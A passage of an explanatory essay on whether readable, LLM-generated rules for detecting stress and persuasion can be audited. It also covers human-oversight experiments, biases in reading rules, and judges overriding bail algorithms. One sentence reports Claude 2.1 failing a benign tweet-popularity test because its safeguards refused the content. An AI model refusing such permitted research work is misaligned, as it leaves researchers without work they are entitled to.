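The rules read well, but the first can't work as written. The model is given one post at a time, so it can't detect whether someone posts erratically. It can only check for changes of tone within the post, or guess.

### Accuracy beside other methods

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on forums and text collections that the model had not learned from.

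| Method | Stress, GPT-4o-mini | Stress, Llama 3.1 70B | Persuasion, GPT-4o-mini | Persuasion, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules or examples | 64.6 | 64.6 | 81.2 | 85.6 |
| Three examples (few-shot) | 75.0 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Rules written without papers or data | 65.0 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| Rules from papers | 67.7 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Rules from data (HypoGeniC) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
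| Rules from papers and data, best version | 79.2 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 88.8 |

Learning rules from data clearly helps in detecting stress. Llama, however, detected persuasion almost as well with rules it wrote before seeing any data, and GPT-4o-mini did better with such rules than with those it learned from data alone. The persuasion rules may therefore mostly reflect the models' prior assumptions about persuasive writing.

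The comparison with few-shot prompting is a bit unfair, because that method gets three examples while HypoGeniC learns from 200. The last row also shows the best of three versions for each column, so part of its lead may be luck.

GPT-4o-mini's best stress rules scored higher on unfamiliar forums (79%) than on new posts from the forums they came from (71%). Stressed posts may be harder to pick out in the original forums because nearly everyone in a forum on post-traumatic stress, for example, writes about distressing things.

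A fairer rival is a model fine-tuned on many more examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, made this comparison on seven tasks, including stress and persuasion. The averages were:

| | New sources | Same sources as the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| Rules from papers and data, applied by Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 76.0% |

On new sources, the readable rules and the fine-tuned model differ by less than one point, which is well within the margin of error. On familiar sources, the rules score almost nine points lower, probably because the fine-tuned model learned quirks of those sources that don't help elsewhere. The rules also need a black box to apply them, and the one used, Qwen, is about nine times larger than the fine-tuned model.

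People can also apply the rules. Liu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave half of them three rules for each task. Accuracy rose from 59% to 73% at telling AI-written stories from human ones, and from 57% to 65% at spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants reported using at least one rule for over 90% of the texts. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because the groups were small and they had picked the three rules by hand. They didn't test whether rules help people detect stress or persuasion.

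### Patterns that a model doesn't expect

Nobody knows the true rules for identifying stress, so a test on real posts can't show what a model missed. *HypoBench* therefore also includes artificial data with known rules. It scores each model by multiplying the share of relevant facts the model found by how correctly it described their effects. If a rule uses four facts, and a model finds three and describes their effects 80% correctly, it scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%.

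The best score fell from 94% when a single fact decided the outcome to 39% when the outcome depended on a decision tree four questions deep.

The researchers then reversed some of the rules, so that a college admitted students with an F in maths instead of an A. Most models still found the reversed rules when they were simple, but average scores fell below 15% when they were more complex. Language models evidently find patterns more easily when the patterns match their prior assumptions about the world.

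This is worrying for an auditor because a language model may favour a rule that fits a stereotype and miss an equally accurate one that doesn't. A decision-tree algorithm chooses splits by how well they fit the data, without prior assumptions about which groups of people are anxious or dishonest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, HypoGeniC, has little protection against confirming stereotypes when the data seem to support them, and warn that it could be "potentially harmful to use HypoGeniC in a real-world setting without proper oversight".

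### What stays hidden when the rules are readable

To classify a post, the researchers give the language model all twenty rules and the post, and tell it to work out which rules apply before it answers. Consider this invented post:

```
I told my boss I can't come in this week, and I feel so much better.
```

Under the second rule in the table of examples, the writer's avoidance of a duty suggests stress, but the writer's attempt to tackle a problem suggests no stress. The rules don't resolve this conflict, so the label depends on the model, which also determines how much weight the other nineteen rules get. The model can be prompted to generate an explanation, but that may be no more faithful than other post-hoc explanations.

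Someone labelled as stressed could read all twenty rules and still not know which ones led to the label. A rule about a recorded number is easier to check. If a list flags anyone with more than three earlier offences, two clerks with the same file will reach the same answer. The file may be wrong, and the rule may be unfair, but the defendant can repeat the calculation and point to the mistake.

Swapping the model that applies the rules shows how much depends on it. Liu and colleagues did this with their best rules:

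| Model that wrote the rules | Model that applied them | Stress | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.2% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 89.4% |

In the second row, accuracy on stress fell by seven points although the rules were the same. The two models must therefore have disagreed about at least 7% of the posts, and probably more, since some disagreements cancel out. The researchers see these results as evidence that rules transfer well between models, which is fair for persuasion. But the drop on stress means that a person can get a different result from the same published rules after a software update.

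When the researchers paraphrased their prompts, one set-up's accuracy at detecting stress ranged from 71% to 83%, although the average change across all tasks was tiny. Safety training can also lower accuracy. In the first HypoGeniC study, Claude 2.1 with few-shot prompting got only 0.3% of a tweet-popularity test right, because the tweets' sensitive content triggered its safeguards.

The model might not even use the rules. It picks the more persuasive text over 80% of the time without any rules, so most of its correct answers don't prove that it used them. An auditor could test this by reversing a rule, so that calls to action count against a text. If the predictions don't change, the rule isn't affecting them.

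One advantage of letting a language model interpret the rules is that it can use context. Earlier researchers had found that the word "future" was more common in fake hotel reviews, while one of HypoGeniC's rules links future travel plans to genuine reviews. Both could be right, since a reviewer might also use the word to vow never to return. A rule that counts words treats both uses the same, but a language model can usually distinguish them.

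Some designs let a reader follow more of the decision. In one version of HypoGeniC, the model applies each relevant rule separately, and the program adds up the votes, weighted by each rule's accuracy on the training data. If a rule with 70% accuracy points to stress and two rules with 60% and 65% point the other way, the answer is "no stress", by 1.25 to 0.70. A reader can check this sum and see which rule to dispute. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) similarly uses a language model's output as input to a separate classifier. As with the bird photographs, a reader can then follow the last step but not how the measurements behind it were made.

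*Persuasion Index* (2026) scores texts on defined features of their language, such as how many personal pronouns they contain. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) puts each proposed rule through a formal statistical test instead of relying on its accuracy. This should remove rules that only seemed to work, but it can't remove a rule that is accurate and unfair.

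### Labelling people as stressed

None of these studies used its stress rules on people in practice. But Liu and colleagues ran their whole process with GPT-4o-mini for about 60 cents, so an employer, insurer or advertiser could afford to build and use a stress detector, and the people it labelled might never find out.

Many of the labels would be wrong. Suppose a company checks posts by 1,000 employees, 100 of whom are stressed, and the rules are 79% accurate for both groups:

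| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 79 | 21 |
| Not stressed | 189 | 711 |

The false discovery rate is 189/268, or 71%, so most of the people flagged are fine. A counsellor could offer everyone on the list a chat with little harm, but a manager who used it to decide on promotions would do a lot of harm, and would also punish the 79 people who really are struggling.

The rule about addiction might mislabel people as stressed. Its example is a past-tense description of having been a severe addict, so someone writing about years of recovery could match the rule as easily as someone in the middle of a crisis. A reader can spot this problem and rewrite the rule, which would be impossible with a fine-tuned network. But the model might still treat addiction as a sign of stress, because it can do so without a rule.

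That example also raises a privacy problem, because the published rule repeats what appears to be an exact quotation from a Reddit post. If the phrase were longer or more unusual, someone could search for it and find the post's author. Zhou and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee their method's rules won't reveal personal information from the data. Publishing the rules allows outsiders to audit them, but someone should check them for quotations first.

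A subtler danger is that labellers may misread writers whose dialect or culture differs from their own. Online workers labelled the posts, so the labels record whether a stranger thought the writer sounded stressed. A writer from a community where blunt or dramatic language is normal may seem upset to an outsider, while one who was brought up to play down problems may seem calm when stressed. Rules based on these labels would repeat such misreadings, and a test against the same kind of labels would count them as correct.

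The size of this effect is unclear because Liu and colleagues report accuracy for all writers together, not by dialect, nationality or first language. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), a related study, reports that a simple classifier based on short strings of letters detected emotionally loaded language with an F1 of 0.68 in Polish, 0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.32 in Russian. Language models given no examples performed moderately and about equally well across the languages. They may therefore handle variation better than simpler methods, but differences between dialects of one language could be harder to notice than differences between languages.

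To find out, an auditor would need posts from several communities, labelled by the writers themselves or by people who share their background. Reading the rules wouldn't be enough, because none of the published examples mentions dialect, and any bias could lie entirely in how the model judges whether someone's tone has changed.

### Using persuasion rules to persuade

A rule that identifies persuasive writing can also be used to produce it. Someone could paste the three persuasion rules into a chatbot and ask for a fundraising letter or propaganda. A language model already wrote half of the texts in the persuasion dataset, following instructions to make them more or less persuasive.

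The rules found so far would not add much to a propagandist's skills, because advice such as using strong verbs and calls to action is already standard for copywriters. Some of the rules may also be wrong. In the collections that *Persuasion Index* analyses, rhetorical questions and direct address do not reliably mark the more persuasive argument, contrary to a rule that Liu and colleagues' model took from a research paper.

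The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. In the persuasion pairs, human judges decided which text used more persuasive language, and nobody checked whether it changed a reader's mind. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* points out that a successful argument also differs from a changed belief, because people don't always change their beliefs openly. The experiment on headlines is the closest to real behaviour, since it used clicks. The best rules were right 64% of the time there, compared with about 90% when predicting the judges' opinions. Language models are apparently much better at recognising what sounds persuasive than at predicting how readers will respond.

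A platform with millions of users could still profit from a rule that is right 64% of the time by applying it to every headline it publishes. It could also learn separate rules for different audiences. *Persuasion Index* finds that the language that tends to persuade varies with the topic and the side the writer takes. If it also varies between groups of readers, rules learned from the clicks of lonely or frightened people would be more useful to a manipulator than general advice, and those people would have good reason to object to the rules.

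Once a platform publishes its rules for spotting manipulative text, writers can avoid the listed features or have a language model do it for them. Detectors may also learn to recognize AI writing rather than persuasion. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compares 1,500 persuasive texts by people with AI-generated counterparts, and finds that simple classifiers can use measurable features of style to tell the two apart. Since every pair in Liu and colleagues' persuasion data contains one text by a language model, a classifier could score well partly by identifying which text sounds like AI. The models were instructed to weaken some texts and strengthen others, which limits this shortcut but may not remove it. A detector that relied on it would flag a harmless letter polished with a chatbot and miss a manipulative one written without AI.

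## Experiments on whether people can check a readable model

The case for readable models depends on the assumption that a person who can follow a model will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people. Seeing how a model worked didn't help people correct its large errors, and in some of the experiments it made them worse at correcting them.

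### Pricing apartments with a model's help

The participants, recruited online, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Most also had help from a linear regression, a weighted sum of its inputs that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

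In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth group had no model. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

Everyone practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it valued the three-bathroom apartment $700,000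 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

People who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately, and those who saw all eight did worst, behind people who saw no weights.

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw a model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden weights. Departing from the model's predictions made their own estimates less accurate, since the model was better on average than they were.

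People who could see the model's weights corrected its inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, both groups deviated from the prediction by about the same amount, but people with no model gave more accurate estimates than people with one.

### Why visible weights might hide an error

The researchers then varied the experiment to find out why:

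| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correction of large errors when weights were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to typical US levels | worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | people priced each apartment before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

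The third experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved halfway to the prediction. The average weight of advice was about the same for a model with two visible weights as for one with eight hidden weights. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" didn't change the average either.

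Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights might make errors harder to catch. People studying the weights may overlook the odd apartment because they have too much information to take in, or they may stay close to a number already in view, which is called anchoring. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, and it was too high, whereas those who didn't know them often assumed that the model would predict a lower price because of the odd layout, which gave them a better anchor.

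The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and visible weights still made people worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. A red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of the difference, which fits the idea of information overload.

The participants were lay people paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, and the model they saw was a weighted sum. The researchers say results might differ with a rule list, which could be easier to understand, or with professionals, who might know which cases are unusual.

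### Three ways to misread a rule

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, list twenty cognitive biases, or predictable errors of judgement, that might distort how people read rules. Three are easy to show with invented rules.

The first rule might mislead someone who misunderstands "and":

```
IF low income AND new job THEN refuse
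```

Among the ten loan applicants, this rule refuses the two who meet both conditions. But "and" can also join two groups, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". Someone who read the rule that way would think it refused six of the ten. In an earlier psychology experiment that Kliegr and colleagues cite, about a quarter of participants understood "and" this way.

The next two rules show insensitivity to sample size:

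```
IF florist                        THEN refuse   (right for 9 of 10 past borrowers)
IF missed payments AND new job    THEN refuse   (right for 800 of 1,000)
```

People tend to prefer a rule that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 80% of the time, although the 90% figure comes from only ten borrowers. The first rule's true accuracy could easily be as low as 60%, while the second's is probably within three points of 80%.

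The last rule invites confusion of the inverse, which means mixing up the probability of A given B with that of B given A:

```
IF more than 4 past addresses THEN investigate   (right for 30 of 50)
```

Of the people with that many addresses, 60% had received too much benefit. If the city overpaid 600 people in all, only 5% of them have that many addresses, and the rule misses the other 95%. A hasty reader might confuse the two shares and conclude that 60% of overpaid people have that many addresses.

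Kliegr and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as giving counts instead of percentages. They took their findings from psychology and did not test them on people reading machine-learned rules, but they call for such tests.

### Whether longer rules seem more plausible

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, ran online experiments in which 390 people judged which of two rules seemed more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long one, and in most pairs the two covered similar numbers of cases with similar accuracy. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

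The table shows the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the mushroom figures and the first city figure differ clearly from zero.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Correlation after screening for "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | −0.01 | not reported |

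People never preferred the shorter rules overall, and for two subjects they preferred the longer ones. The last column shows results from new participants, who also had to answer test questions that required understanding "and" correctly. The preference for long rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms, so misreading "and" is only part of the explanation. With these questions, 31% of people failed the quiz for cities and 44% for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% without them.

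In another experiment, the researchers told people how accurate each film rule was and how many films it covered. People then preferred the more accurate rules regardless of how many films the rules covered, as expected if people are insensitive to sample size.

The rules people find easiest to use aren't always the ones they find most plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which people answered questions about smaller models faster and more accurately. But Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules for being too short. This is a problem for auditors, because a few uninformative conditions may make a false rule look better founded.

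### When officials and clinicians overrule a score

Professionals have training and local knowledge that online volunteers lack, but they can still trust a score too much or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias, or deferring too much to a system, with algorithm aversion, or ignoring a system after seeing it make mistakes. US judges often override risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

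In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not affect the result. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. If the judge's 80 missed court or were rearrested more often than the algorithm's 80 would, the judge was worse than the algorithm at predicting these outcomes.

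Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. In their overrides, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance.

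The best judges used the recorded facts much as the others did, but made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

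Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve how judges use algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

The evidence on doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines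 less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

Overrides can also widen racial gaps. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), reports that these recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how far they followed them.

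*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* finds the same pattern for low and moderate scores, and that judges in whiter counties followed the score more. So a score that is equally reliable for both groups can still lead to unequal decisions.

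### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments, including the EU in its rules on automated decisions, treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

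Green argues that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. A token reviewer is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly, as most of the bail judges did, or trust the system too much. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations, which are meant to make oversight meaningful, can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

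Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS partly because judges could overrule it, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green calls this reasoning circular, since there is no reason to use a score unless it can change some sentences, and if it does, the court has to deal with its faults.

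Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the system's vendors blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

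The evidence is arguably less one-sided than Green suggests. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The best tenth of bail judges also show that a person and an algorithm can do better together. Green cites the apartment experiments as evidence that transparency makes errors harder to detect, but the effect disappeared when people made their own estimate first or got a warning.

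Better design might therefore make oversight work. Green accepts that this is an open question and sees promise in having people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for effective oversight. But Green doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch the errors.

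Another reply to Green is that having no reviewers can be worse, as with Australia's Robodebt. But Green doesn't propose leaving decisions to algorithms, and Robodebt would have struggled to pass the review that Green wants before adoption. Angelova and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that agencies learn from their best decision-makers and limit the discretion of the worst. An agency would first have to measure how well each person decides, which few agencies do.

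### Readable models compared with post-hoc explanations

A direct test for auditors would plant the same errors in a readable model and in a black box with a post-hoc explanation, give each to a different group of professionals, and count how many errors each group found. The closest recent studies either don't include a readable model or don't run this kind of test.

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 non-experts to judge a model's classifications of characters in Kannada, an Indian script. Their post-hoc method shows people examples that are typical of a class. People who saw these examples identified the model's errors better and faster than people who saw examples chosen only for similarity, and they still accepted its correct answers at an appropriate rate. An explanation can therefore help people catch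 a model's mistakes without revealing how the model works, at least in a visual task like this one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only interpretable models. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some of these nine said the model was interpretable by nature, and others mentioned user studies or comparisons with expert knowledge. None used a numerical measure. *Position* calls this reasonable because they had no separate explanation to check. But people can misunderstand a readable model. The participants who saw all eight weights had a completely faithful account of the apartment model and were the worst at predicting what it would do.

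### Auditing a model before use or reviewing each case

An expert who audits a model before anyone uses it has an easier task than an official who reviews individual cases. The auditor can take days, try unusual inputs and ignore the pressure to decide about a particular person. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined their own model this way. They saw from its weight of $350,000 per bathroom that it would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they designed a test around such an apartment. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The people who caught the asthma rule were also examining a model that no hospital had yet used on patients.

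An auditor also has to find a fault only once. If a bad rule would give 200 applicants the wrong decision and caseworkers catch 40% of those errors, 120 people still get the wrong decision. An auditor who deletes the rule beforehand protects all 200.

The evidence therefore favours expert audits over case-by-case review as the main safeguard, but it comes from examples, not controlled trials. Successful audits are also more likely to become known, because the errors that auditors miss may never be found. Experts can miss a false rule that seems plausible, and Amsterdam discovered its model's reversed disparities only by running a pilot.

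Case-by-case review is most useful when the reviewer knows something relevant that the model doesn't, such as that a defendant has a place in a treatment programme. An audit can make this review more effective. For example, if an auditor knows that a model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, they can have the software flag every such apartment for reviewers. This kind of warning helped people in the fourth experiment.
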